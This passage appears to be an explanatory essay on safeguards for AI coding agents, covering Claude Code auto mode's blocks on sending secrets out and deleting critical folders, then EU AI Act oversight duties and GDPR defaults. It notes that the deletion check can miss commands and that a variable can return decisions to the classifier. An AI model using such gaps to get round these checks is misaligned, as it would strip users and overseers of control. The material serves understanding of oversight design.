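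Auto mode's hard block on sending private code or passwords to an outside destination is a rule of this kind. Anthropic tells a user who wants to send them to leave auto mode or run the command herself, so that a model doesn't decide whether she agreed. A firm limit is sensible here, given how often the classifier mistook vague remarks for consent. Leaked data can't be recalled, and it may belong to her customers or her employer.

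Auto mode also doesn't approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the home folder or another critical location, and Claude Code prompts the user instead. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to answer before Claude Code denies the command, so that an unattended session can carry on with other work. After three of these prompts go unanswered, Claude Code stops prompting and denies such commands immediately until the user sends a new message. But the check can miss some commands, and a user can hand the decision back to the classifier by changing a variable.

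A person who controls her own computer can get around both limits, but a company can set firmer ones through the deny rules that Anthropic recommends. For shared branches, the best place for a firm rule is the server, where a team can protect its important branches whatever agent or setting a colleague uses. This lets the people who would lose their work decide how firm the rule should be.

Many of the people an agent affects can't change its settings. A job applicant, for example, can't choose how closely a recruiter supervises the software that ranks her application. The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, disregard or override their output,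 and stop them.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the way people use it, so automated review with a good means of stopping the system might be enough in some cases. But a developer and its business customer can't agree to waive oversight. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary programming agent generally falls outside both categories.

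The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data needed for each purpose. Their default settings also must not make a person's data available to an unlimited number of people unless that person intervenes. A company that offers an assistant to the public therefore can't set it to publish users' details by default and rely on them to turn that off. The company can't change this rule, but a user can still choose to publish her own details.
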